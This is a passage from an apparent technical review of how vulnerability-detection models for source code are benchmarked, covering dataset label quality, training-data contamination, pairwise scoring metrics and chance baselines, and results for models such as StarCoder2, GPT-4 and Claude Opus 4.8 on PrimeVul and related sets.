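Risse and Böhme conclude that models trained on Devign cannot distinguish vulnerable functions from patched ones, but that does not fully explain the 43.4% score. A model that ignored the patch would give both versions the same label and score exactly 50%. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so it must have labeled the vulnerable version safe and the patched version vulnerable in at least 41% of the pairs. It was therefore responding to some difference between the two versions, usually in the wrong direction. One possible cause is formatting, since the vulnerable functions came from CodeXGLUE while Risse and Böhme extracted the patched ones from the repositories. If so, the low score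 is still a sign of shortcut learning, but it is a poor measure of how well CodeBERT distinguishes patched functions from vulnerable ones.

### BenchVul and TitanVul

Li and colleagues built BenchVul, a single test set for models trained on many different datasets, to measure the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. They merged the seven datasets they had checked for duplicates and selected pairs from the result. BenchVul has 50 vulnerable functions and 50 patched ones for each of the 25 most dangerous CWEs, as listed by MITRE, which runs the CWE system. A language model removed commits that looked unrelated to security, and the first author reviewed the rest. Seven other researchers then checked 275 pairs and accepted 92% of them.

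Some of the 25 categories had too few real examples. For these, Li and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write vulnerable functions and their repairs, which GPT-4o checked before the human review.

TitanVul, the training set from the same project, contains 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes, drawn from the same seven sources. One language model agent judged whether each change fixed a vulnerability, another criticised that judgement, and a third gave the final score. Li and colleagues removed any function that was also in BenchVul.

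The table shows the accuracy of UniXcoder after training on each dataset. Half of BenchVul is vulnerable, so guessing would give 50%.

| Training set | Held-out part of the same dataset | BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| SafeCoder | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| CleanVul | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| DiverseVul | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% |
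| PrimeVul | 54.9% | 64% |

The model trained on BigVul had the best score on its own dataset and the worst on BenchVul, where it flagged about 89% of functions as vulnerable, including patched ones. More training data did not solve this failure to generalize. When Li and colleagues trained UniXcoder on all the public datasets combined, it scored 64.7%.

TitanVul's lead is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues credit the quality of its labels, which is probably part of the reason. But the model trained on TitanVul scored 18 points higher on BenchVul than on held-out TitanVul functions. Such a gain on unfamiliar data is unusual and suggests that BenchVul is an easier test. BenchVul contains only flaws that a reader can recognise from the function alone, and some are textbook cases written by a language model.

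TitanVul and BenchVul also share sources and went through similar screening by language models, so BenchVul resembles TitanVul more than it resembles BigVul. Programming language also affects the comparison, because BenchVul includes many flaws typical of web applications, whereas BigVul and PrimeVul consist mainly of C and C++. On the 230 C and C++ pairs in BenchVul, TitanVul's lead over PrimeVul shrinks to 2.4 points (73.0% against 70.6%), while BigVul remains far behind at 55.2%.

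Li and colleagues also added 100 synthetic vulnerabilities per category to TitanVul, which raised accuracy on BenchVul from 76.7% to 87.4%. The added vulnerabilities came from the same procedure as the synthetic functions in BenchVul. The team made sure that no function appeared in both sets, but the model could still have learned the style of the generated code.

### What general models may already have read

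Researchers can remove every copy from a dataset they use for fine-tuning, but they can't control what text a general language model was pretrained on. The public text used to train a model such as GPT-4 may include a vulnerable project's source code before and after the repair, the fixing commit, the CVE record, articles about the flaw, and the benchmark itself. This overlap is called contamination, and splitting the benchmark by date does not prevent it. PrimeVul's newest functions were public by early 2024, before the training cutoff of any recent model.

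Few developers publish their training data, so direct checks for leakage mostly rely on StarCoder, an open model for code. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with StarCoder's training data and found an average overlap of 0.7% for those in C and C++. *VulKey* (2026), a study of automatic repair, found 13 of 435 PrimeVul test samples (3%) in the same data. For commercial models, *Chasing Shadows* found no PrimeVul content in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and no evidence that the models it tested had been trained on PrimeVul's functions or commits.

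These results make it less likely that models are reproducing memorized benchmark data, but checking for matching code cannot show whether a model was trained on a description of the flaw. StarCoder also dates from 2023, and its training data may not resemble that of newer models.

Another approach is to compare a model's results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training cutoff. The training data cannot include reports of the later vulnerabilities, although it may well include the vulnerable code, which is often public for years before anyone finds the problem. If memorized reports were inflating scores, scores should be lower on vulnerabilities disclosed after the cutoff.

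So far, researchers have not found a clear drop in scores on vulnerabilities from after a model's training cutoff. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) tested GPT-4 on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 and concluded that it kept its predictive power. *JavaVulBench* (2026) splits a set of Java vulnerabilities at each model's cutoff. For the newest models, up to 59% of the test set predates the cutoff, yet the four strongest commercial models had a higher F1 on the later part. The paper's explanation is that the older vulnerabilities happen to be harder. That may be right, but a difference in difficulty could just as easily hide the effect of memorization, which is a weakness of the method.

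*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different task, in which an AI agent had to reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. The researchers first checked that the types of flaw were similar on both sides of the cutoff. In the stronger of two configurations, the agent succeeded in 34 of 58 cases from before the cutoff (58.6%) and 22 of 42 from after it (52.4%). In the weaker one, the rates were 48.3% and 45.2%. Both gaps are in the direction expected if memory helped the agent, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the larger gap runs from roughly 14 points in favour of the newer cases to 26 in favour of the older ones.

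In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) tested vulnerability detection on 834 vulnerable and patched samples from the Linux kernel, 206 of them from CVEs published in 2025. They ran eight models as released and 15 fine-tuned versions, and found no measurable advantage from contamination. They also looked for the older CVEs in common fine-tuning datasets, including PrimeVul. In 84% of cases where a CVE appeared, the dataset lacked the vulnerable function or had matched it inconsistently, so a model could have learned little from the overlap.

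That check covers the fine-tuning data but not what the models saw in pretraining. The study's best detection score was also only 52.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Memorization could hardly have inflated scores that low, so the result is weak evidence about contamination in models that score well.

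## How detection scores are computed and what chance looks like

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a test like Zibaeirad and Vieira's, where half the functions are vulnerable, but the chance score is harder to see on most other tests. PrimeVul's full test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 benign functions, so a program that labels every function benign is 97.3% accurate.

A model that found 300 of the 695 vulnerabilities and raised 400 false alarms would be far more useful. But it would make 795 mistakes (395 misses and 400 false alarms), compared with the program's 695, so its accuracy would be lower, at 96.9%. When one class is very rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how a model handles the common one, which is known as the base-rate problem.

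That program's F1 is zero, but F1 changes with the share of vulnerable functions. Suppose a detector finds 80% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. On a test set that is half vulnerable, its F1 is 84%. On PrimeVul, where 2.7% of functions are labelled vulnerable, the same detector would find 556 of them and raise about 2,522 false alarms, for an F1 of 29%. F1 scores on PrimeVul therefore can't be compared with those on Devign, where nearly half the functions are labelled vulnerable.

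Ding and colleagues also object that F1 combines misses and false alarms into a single score, so it does not show how many false alarms an analyst would have to review.

### A fixed limit on false alarms

Ding and colleagues propose replacing F1 with the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S), the share of vulnerable functions a classifier misses when it flags at most 0.5% of benign ones. A lower score is better. A fine-tuned classifier gives each function a number, usually an estimated probability that it is vulnerable, and flags the function if the number is above some threshold. Researchers set the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate within the 0.5% limit, since raising it produces fewer false alarms and more misses.

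On PrimeVul, VD-S allows up to 126 false alarms, which is 0.5% of the benign functions. A classifier with a VD-S of 90% finds about 70 of the 695 vulnerable functions and misses about 625. An analyst might have to read as many as 196 flagged functions to find those 70, in which case a little over a third of the warnings would be real. That share of false alarms might be tolerable, but the classifier would still miss nine out of ten vulnerabilities.

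Chance on this measure is 99.5%. A program that flagged 0.5% of all functions at random would find three or four of the 695 vulnerable ones. A detector with a VD-S of 90% finds about twenty times as many, but this is still poor because it misses 90% of them.

Ding and colleagues chose the 0.5% limit and acknowledge that the acceptable rate depends on the setting. In a project with 100,000 benign functions, the limit allows up to 500 false alarms, which may be too many for a small team. The measure also needs a threshold that researchers can adjust. A prompted model that answers only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" has one miss rate and one false-alarm rate, which researchers can't adjust unless the model also gives a confidence score.

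### Pairs and their four outcomes

A model can beat chance on VD-S without recognising any flaw. If functions that parse network packets are vulnerable more often than functions that print help text, a model can score fairly well by flagging packet parsers. Testing the model on a vulnerable function and the patched version of the same function removes that advantage, since both versions parse packets.

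PrimeVul includes 5,480 such pairs, 564 of them in the test set. Ding and colleagues matched each vulnerable function with its version after the fixing commit and kept the pair only if the two shared at least 80% of their text. Some vulnerable functions are unpaired, for instance because the fix deleted them. Cichoń and Dmitruk count 435 test pairs after removing exact duplicates, and several other papers report results on 435 pairs.

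The model judges each function separately, without seeing the other version, so a pair has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Verdict on the vulnerable function | Verdict on the patched function |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct (P-C) | vulnerable | not vulnerable |
| Both-flagged (P-V) | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Both-cleared (P-B) | not vulnerable | not vulnerable |
| Reversed (P-R) | not vulnerable | vulnerable |

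In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) built a test from 100 pairs of Python functions. They point out that the "not vulnerable" label on a patched function means only that the commit fixed the documented vulnerability. The function may still contain a different flaw, and if a model flags it for that reason, the test counts a false alarm.

### Scores for a model that ignores the patch

Cichoń and Dmitruk compare real models with a null model, which flags every function with the same probability *p*, whichever version it receives. The two verdicts in a pair are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

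- both-flagged: *p* × *p* = *p*²
- both-cleared: (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*)²
- pair-correct: *p* × (1 − *p*)
- reversed: (1 − *p*) × *p*, the same as pair-correct

Its F1 follows from the same assumption. It flags a share *p* of the vulnerable functions, so its recall is *p*. It flags just as many patched functions, so half its flags are right and its precision is ½. The F1 formula then gives 2*p* ÷ (1 + 2*p*).

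| Flag rate *p* | Pair-correct | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 81% | 9% | 17% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 64% | 4% | 16% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 67% |

A model that guesses at random has an expected pair-correct score of at most 25%, which it reaches when it flags half of all functions. If it flags every function, its pair-correct score is zero, but its F1 on balanced pairs is 0.67, the highest that guessing can be expected to produce. *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports F1 alongside the false-alarm rate, which is 100% for a model that flags everything.

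Ding and colleagues report that random guessing scored 22.70% pair-correct and 24.65% reversed. The expected value for each is 25%. The reported scores correspond to 128 and 139 of the 564 pairs, so they appear to come from a single run of coin flips.

### The net score and accuracy

The net score is the pair-correct rate minus the reversed rate. It is zero on average for the null model, whose verdicts ignore the patch, because that model reverses as many pairs as it gets right, whatever its flag rate. *VulInstruct* (2025) and Fang and colleagues call the net score VP-S, which is easy to confuse with VD-S, where lower is better.

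On balanced pairs, the net score contains the same information as accuracy. A model gets two verdicts right in a pair-correct pair, one in a both-flagged or both-cleared pair, and none in a reversed pair. With two functions per pair, this gives:

accuracy = (2 × P-C + P-V + P-B) ÷ 2

The four rates add up to 1, so P-V + P-B can be replaced by 1 − P-C − P-R:

accuracy = (1 + P-C − P-R) ÷ 2 = ½ + ½ × net score

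A net score of 10 points thus corresponds to an accuracy of 55%. The published figures for AEGIS, a system of several language model agents, fit the formula. Out of 435 pairs, AEGIS had 59 more correct than reversed, a net score of 13.56 points, and its reported accuracy is 56.78%.

The net score also equals the flag rate on vulnerable functions minus the flag rate on patched ones, because pairs where the model flags both functions add equally to each rate and cancel out.

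Fang and colleagues argue that a model can inflate its net score by flagging heavily. Their example is ReVD, a fine-tuned model that had a higher net score than AEGIS while flagging 58% of patched functions. A model that flags nearly every function will have few reversed pairs, but it will also have few correct ones. For the null model, both fall by exactly the same amount, so the net score doesn't change.

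Heavy flagging limits the net score. A model that flags 90% of all functions must flag at least 80% of the patched ones, so its net score cannot exceed 20 points. The better objection to ReVD is its false-alarm rate. The net score weighs misses and false alarms equally, but a team that has to read every warning may give false alarms more weight.

### How a model can score below 25% and beat chance

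Suppose a model judges 100 pairs of functions and gets 15 pairs right. It flags both functions in 75 pairs, clears both in 7 and reverses the labels in 3. It has then flagged 168 of the 200 functions, or 84%. The table compares this model with a coin flip and with a null model that has the same flag rate.

| | Invented model | Coin flip, on average | Null model at *p* = 84%, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
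| Pair-correct | 15 | 25 | 13.4 |
| Both-flagged | 75 | 25 | 70.6 |
| Both-cleared | 7 | 25 | 2.6 |
| Reversed | 3 | 25 | 13.4 |
| Net score | +12 points | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 56% | 50% | 50% |

The model's pair-correct rate is much lower than a coin flip's, but the model gets five pairs right for every one it reverses, whereas a coin flip would on average reverse as many as it gets right.

The model gave different verdicts on the two functions in 18 pairs, and 15 of those pairs were correct. If it ignored the patch, each of the 18 would be equally likely to come out correct or reversed, and the chance of 15 or more being correct would be about 0.4%. The model is therefore almost certainly responding to something in the patches. It is still not a good detector, since it flags 78 of the 100 patched functions as vulnerable.

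Ding and colleagues made the same mistake when they concluded from GPT-4's best pair-correct rate of 12.94% that the model could not beat random guessing, although its reversed rate was only 8.33%.

Even *p*(1 − *p*) can be too high a chance baseline for pair-correct, because it assumes the two verdicts are independent. Suppose a model flags every function that calls `memcpy` and clears all others. In most pairs, both versions call `memcpy` or neither does, so the model gives them the same verdict and has almost no correct or reversed pairs.

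If the probability of a flag varies from pair to pair, with mean *p*, but is the same for both versions in a pair, the expected pair-correct rate is *p*(1 − *p*) minus the variance of that probability. The expected reversed rate drops by the same amount, so the net score is still zero on average. This matters in practice because Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of 68 models gave both versions the same verdict more often than they would if the verdicts were independent.

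Models with the same net score can also behave differently. A model with 15 correct and 3 reversed pairs has the same net score as one with 40 correct and 28 reversed, though the second is far more erratic. Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend publishing all four rates along with the net score and its confidence interval. They would rank one model above another only if the interval for the difference in their net scores, computed on the same pairs, excludes zero. With 435 pairs, a fifth of which receive different verdicts, the 95% interval for a net score near zero is wide, at about 4 points either way.

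A positive net score shows that a model's verdicts depend on the patch, but not that the model has recognised the flaw. Security fixes usually add code, and in Cichoń and Dmitruk's data the patched function is longer in 87.5% of pairs. A model that was slightly more likely to label a function safe when it had an extra `if` statement could earn a positive net score without working out what the statement checks.

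### Scoring the explanation

Some researchers therefore credit a verdict of "vulnerable" only if the model's explanation names the actual flaw. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct verdict that would earn no credit under this rule. A C function called `get_conn_text` reads past the end of some data in a call to `strncpy`, which copies text up to a length limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the function, but it blamed a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice". A developer who followed that explanation would probably rewrite the `sprintf` call and leave the vulnerability in place.

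Lu and colleagues count such a verdict as a miss, as if the model had called the function safe. Sun and Meng keep the ordinary scores and separately report what they call lucky hits, the share of correctly flagged vulnerable functions that the model explains wrongly. They judge an explanation on whether it gives the right type of weakness, points to the right code, identifies the root cause, and describes an attack that fits the real vulnerability. They count a plausible flaw other than the documented one as wrong, which is strict because a model that found a real but unreported vulnerability would get no credit for it.

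The two papers also treat patched functions differently. Sun and Meng count every flag on a patched function as a false alarm. Lu and colleagues do the same unless the explanation identifies the repair or raises some other concern, in which case they count the answer as correct. Their scores would therefore not be comparable even if both papers had used the same pairs.

These rules also change the score a model would get by guessing. If a model flags every function as vulnerable and all its explanations fail, its accuracy is 0% under Lu and colleagues' scoring, compared with 50% under ordinary scoring. A model that labels every function "not vulnerable" still gets 50%, because that verdict needs no explanation to count as correct. The rule therefore favours models that flag fewer functions, and neither 50% accuracy nor 25% pair-correct works as a general benchmark for guessing.

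### Using another model as the judge

Most researchers now use a language model to compare each explanation with the real flaw. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 4,560 answers. Sun and Meng give the judge model the CVE description, the commit message, the code change, the CWE labels and the explanation. *VulInstruct* also uses a model to check explanations against the CVE description, patch and commit message.

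A model acting as judge may favour reasoning that resembles its own. Sun and Meng chose GPT-4.1 as the judge because it was not among the models they tested, although one of those, GPT-5.2, comes from the same company. In Lu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 wrote the reference explanations and then used them to judge answers. They reduced this risk by testing only on 114 vulnerabilities whose causes people had verified. For 100 of these, two of the researchers worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's explanation, and their conclusions matched it every time.

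The available checks found that judges wrongly rejected explanations more often than they wrongly accepted them, although a judge that has seen the patch might read the right answer into a vague explanation. Lu and colleagues reviewed 200 explanations that GPT-5 had accepted and 200 that it had rejected, and found it wrong on 1.5% of the accepted explanations and 9% of the rejected. If those rates hold for all 4,560 answers, GPT-5 wrongly rejected about 256 explanations and wrongly accepted about 26, so the models' explanations were somewhat better than their scores suggest.

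*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes a smaller check with the same pattern. Two security PhD students independently judged 50 reported findings and agreed on all of them. The judge model's verdicts matched theirs on 48, and the other two were findings it rejected even though they matched the known vulnerability. The researchers then reviewed every match the judge had accepted in the full evaluation and found one mistake.

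## How models score once the data are corrected

Ding and colleagues compared how models score on BigVul, an older dataset, and PrimeVul, a corrected one. They fine-tuned two copies of each of five open models, one on BigVul and one on PrimeVul, then tested the BigVul copies on both datasets and the PrimeVul copies on PrimeVul. The models ranged from CodeT5, with 60 million parameters, to StarCoder2 and CodeGen2.5, with 7 billion.

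StarCoder2's F1 was 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. The fourth column below gives the share of vulnerable functions it found (100% minus its VD-S) when it could flag at most 0.5% of benign ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Found at the 0.5% limit | Pair-correct | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 30.9% | 35.23% | 2.18% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 3.2% | 0.89% | 0.53% |
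| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 10.4% | 2.30% | 1.24% |

### What the drop from 68% to 3% consists of

Part of the drop occurs because the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another. Training and testing on PrimeVul raises F1 to 18.05%, so the change of dataset accounts for about 15 of the 65 points lost.

Another part of the drop in F1 comes from PrimeVul's smaller share of vulnerable functions, which lowers F1 even when a detector's error rates stay the same. StarCoder2's error rates on BigVul can be estimated from its F1 and accuracy (96.20%) there, assuming that 4.5% to 6% of the test functions are vulnerable. A detector with those error rates would have an F1 of about 56% on PrimeVul. The smaller share of vulnerable functions therefore explains around 12 points of the drop, and nearly 40 points remain after accounting for both this and the transfer.

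The share of vulnerable functions that models find also falls on the corrected data. With its false positive rate capped at 0.5%, StarCoder2 found 30.9% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, but only 10.4% in PrimeVul, even after training on PrimeVul. This measure does not depend on the ratio of vulnerable to safe functions in each dataset.

PrimeVul differs from BigVul in its labels, its handling of duplicates and its split by date. Ding and colleagues did not test these changes separately, so their experiment cannot show how much each lowered the scores.

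The other four models followed the same pattern. Their F1 was 62.88–67.30% on BigVul, fell to 1.91–5.82% on PrimeVul, and rose to 19.61–21.43% after training on PrimeVul. Size made no visible difference, since CodeT5 scored 19.70%, slightly more than StarCoder2, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

StarCoder2 trained on PrimeVul had an F1 of 18.05% and an accuracy of 97.02%, which means it found about 85 of the 695 vulnerable test functions and raised about 160 false alarms. The copy trained on BigVul found about 12 of the vulnerable functions and raised about 70 false alarms.

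The StarCoder2 model trained on PrimeVul labeled both functions safe in 498 of the 564 pairs and both vulnerable in 46. It got 13 pairs right and reversed 7. Random guessing would get at least 13 of those 20 right about 13% of the time, so this result is little evidence that StarCoder2 can tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions. For all five models trained on PrimeVul, the percentage of pairs they got right minus the percentage they reversed was between −0.2 and +1.1 points.

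StarCoder2 still did far better than random flagging at the 0.5% limit. It could pick out vulnerable functions from mostly unrelated ones but could not tell them from their repaired versions. The simplest explanation is that it had learned which kinds of function tend to have vulnerabilities.

By contrast, StarCoder2 had a net score of 33 points on BigVul's pairs. If that score came from recognising missing checks, at least part of it should have carried over to PrimeVul, but almost none did. The score more likely came from copied functions and other peculiarities of BigVul.

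### Class weights and contrastive learning

Ding and colleagues then tried two changes to the training of UniXcoder, a model with 125 million parameters. PrimeVul has about 32 benign functions for every vulnerable one, so a model can keep its training error low by calling nearly everything benign. One change was to count each mistake on a vulnerable function 5, 20, 30 or 40 times as much as a mistake on a benign one. F1 rose slightly, but at the 0.5% limit the model still missed around 90% of vulnerable functions, which suggests that the weights mainly made it flag more functions.

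Ding and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, which trains a model's internal representations directly. The model learns to give similar representations to a function and a slightly perturbed version of it, and different representations to different functions. The basic form separates the representations of any two functions, even if both are vulnerable, so they added a variant that separates functions only if their labels differ.

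| UniXcoder trained with | F1 | Found at the 0.5% limit | Pair-correct | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | 21.43% | 10.8% | 1.60% | 1.24% |
| Basic contrastive learning | 21.73% | 9.9% | 1.77% | 1.06% |
| Label-aware contrastive learning | 24.46% | 9.5% | 2.30% | 0.35% |

The label-aware variant got 13 pairs right and reversed 2. That split would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so the training may have made the model slightly sensitive to patches, although the result is less convincing because it was picked from several variants. The effect hardly matters in practice, because the model gave both functions the same verdict in the other 549 pairs and found fewer vulnerabilities at the 0.5% limit than before.

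### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Much larger models did somewhat better. To save money, Ding and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only on the 564 pairs. One prompt included two solved examples, and another asked the model to write out its reasoning before the verdict (chain of thought). They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all the vulnerable training functions and three times as many benign ones. The accuracy column below is derived from the pair-correct and reversed rates.

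| Model and set-up | Pair-correct | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Reversed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.67% | 13.83% | 77.84% | 2.66% | 51.5% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 6.21% | 4.79% | 83.51% | 5.50% | 50.4% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.24% | 5.32% | 90.96% | 2.48% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.14% | 71.63% | 21.45% | 1.77% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 12.94% | 54.26% | 24.47% | 8.33% | 52.3% |
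| Random guess | 22.70% | 26.24% | 26.42% | 24.65% | 49.0% |

GPT-4's accuracy was about 52% with either prompt. Chain of thought more than doubled its pair-correct rate, but the reversed rate rose almost as much, so the net score rose only from 3.4 to 4.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.6 is about 1 to 8 points, so GPT-4 was probably responding to the patches, but so weakly that its verdicts would be almost useless to a developer.

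The accuracies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by less than two points, but the models made opposite errors. In most pairs, GPT-3.5 labeled both functions benign and GPT-4 labeled both vulnerable. Fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 label both functions benign in even more pairs. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the ratio of benign to vulnerable functions in its training data, which the model seems to have reproduced in its predictions.

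### Why tests on single functions look better

Some later scores on PrimeVul are much higher. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on seven coding tasks, including vulnerability detection on PrimeVul functions. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest accuracy, at 69.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 67.3%.

They tested on 200 single functions drawn at random, not on pairs, with about half of them vulnerable and half benign. At most 6,968 of PrimeVul's 228,800 benign functions, or 3%, can be patched versions of its vulnerable functions. The rest are functions that a fixing commit left unchanged. So only about three of the roughly 100 benign functions in the sample would be patched versions.

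This makes the task easier, because a model can again use the general clues that pairs remove. For example, it can label a short function that only returns a stored setting as safe, without analysing anything.

Results on the balanced sample also don't show how many false alarms a model would raise when most functions are benign. If Claude Sonnet 4 were wrong about 30.5% of the time on both vulnerable and benign functions, it would find about 483 of the 695 vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's full test set. It would also raise about 7,700 false alarms, so only about one warning in 17 would be correct.

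Even on this easier test, 19 of the 26 models scored below 60%. One of them, o3-mini, scored 97.0% when asked to work out the inputs or outputs of short programs but 50.5% at detecting vulnerabilities. With 200 functions, each score has a sampling error of about 6 or 7 points either way, so Claude Sonnet 4's lead over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues used three wordings of each prompt, because wording can change the results. When they compared prompts for vulnerability detection and code review, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rank among the models varied from 3rd to 18th. They also tested PrimeVul pairs, but they showed the model both versions at once. Comparing two versions is a different task from judging one function alone, so these results are not comparable with those from tests that show each function separately.

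### Different counts of the same pairs

Papers also differ on how many pairs PrimeVul contains. Ding and colleagues report 4,354 training pairs, 562 validation pairs and 564 test pairs. *Reva* (2026) gives 3,789, 480 and 435 for the same three sets, and *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) also gives 435 test pairs.

Removing exact duplicates may not explain the lower count, because *Reva* gives 435 as the size of the dataset itself, and the training and validation sets are smaller too. The most likely explanation is that the public files contain fewer pairs than the dataset described in the original paper. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses release v0.1 and counts 433 test pairs whose two versions can be linked by commit.

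The 129 missing pairs made up 23% of the original test set. If they were unusually easy or hard, leaving them out could shift a model's pair-correct rate by several points, so GPT-4's 12.94% on 564 pairs is only roughly comparable with later scores on 435 pairs.

A "PrimeVul score" can come from any of these tests:

| Test | Functions | Benign functions | Accuracy of always answering "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
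| Full test set | 25,911 | mostly unrelated to the vulnerable ones | 97.3% |
| Balanced sample in *TREAT* | 200 | mostly unrelated to the vulnerable ones | about 50% |
| Test pairs in the original paper | 1,128 | patched versions | 50% |
| Test pairs in later papers | 870 | patched versions | 50% |

The main test in *Trusting the Tool* consists of 300 pairs from PrimeVul's training set, which is reasonable because the study trains no models. Scores on PrimeVul's test pairs vary widely between closely related models. *MiST* (2026) reports pair-correct rates from 2.8% to 18.2% for Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, though a pair-correct rate alone cannot show whether a model did better than chance.

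### Newer models under one protocol

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk published a much broader comparison. They gave every model the same prompt, which asked for a verdict on the first line and then a short justification. Each model judged every function three times, with some randomness in its answers, and the majority verdict counted.

They ran seven models through commercial APIs on pairs from six sets. They drew 200 pairs each from PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul (which comes from Linux kernel fixes) and JitVul (which comes from commits linked to CVEs). They also used all 33 pairs in SecLLMHolmes, which are hand-picked and include some artificial ones, and drew 1,000 from their own collection of 5,705 pairs, which they call the pooled set.

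The table gives the PrimeVul results. Some net scores differ by a point from the rates beside them because of rounding.

| Model | Pair-correct | Reversed | Net score | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 18% | 4% | +14 points | 57% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 4% | +14 points | 57% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8% | 1% | +7 points | 53.5% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 11% | +6 points | 53% | 53% |
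| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 4% | +5 points | 52.5% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7% | 1% | +5 points | 52.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 10% | −3 points | 48.5% | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, have nearly identical accuracies. Qwen3-8B's pair-correct score was almost twice as high as Opus's, but it also reversed far more pairs. With 200 pairs, each net score is uncertain by about 4 to 7 points either way, and the interval for Opus extends to roughly zero.

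Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52.5%, almost the same as GPT-4's 52.3% in 2024. The comparison is rough because the prompts and pairs were different, but it shows no sign of the progress that models made on other coding tasks in those two years. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about five points higher than GPT-4. Wrong labels cannot explain scores this low, because the audits found that more than 80% of PrimeVul's labels are correct.

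DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 56.5% on single functions in the test by Gao and colleagues, almost exactly its score on pairs. Unrelated benign functions make a test easier in principle, but they don't raise every model's score.

The pooled set is larger, so its results are more precise.

| Model | Pair-correct | Both-flagged | Both-cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
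| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | +21.7 points | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | +15.8 points | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | +12.6 points | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | +9.5 points | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | +9.2 points | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | +6.8 points | 52.4% |
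| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | +2.6 points | 60.8% |

When Claude Opus 4.8 gave different verdicts on the two functions in a pair, it was right about nine times out of ten. But it rarely did so, and it flagged both functions in more than half the pairs. Grok 4.3 had the best net score of the seven models, but its accuracy was only about 61%.

Averaged over all six sets, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied with net scores of 11.4 points, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (9.3), Qwen3-8B (9.0), GPT-5.2 (5.6), Qwen3-Coder (5.0) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (3.8). The ranking by pair-correct was similar from one set to the next, partly because the 1,000 pooled pairs include 423 from PrimeVul. Differences between neighbouring ranks mean little, though, because only three of 36 comparisons between neighbouring models showed a difference larger than chance would explain.

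### F1 mostly measures how often a model flags

GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 on the pooled set but the third-lowest net score. It flagged about 88% of the functions, and its F1 of 67.2% is barely above the 66.7% a model would get by flagging every function. It also had the highest F1 on five of the six sets, but its pair-correct rate on those five was only 8% to 12%.

Cichoń and Dmitruk checked whether this held across all 42 combinations of seven models and six sets. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 when two measures put the results in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. F1 had a correlation of +0.86 with the both-flagged rate but only +0.16 with the pair-correct rate (interval −0.16 to +0.46), so F1 gives almost no indication of how many pairs a model gets right.

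The same mismatch appears in earlier papers. On JitVul, GPT-4o with a plain prompt had an F1 of 65.96% but got 1.02% of pairs right.

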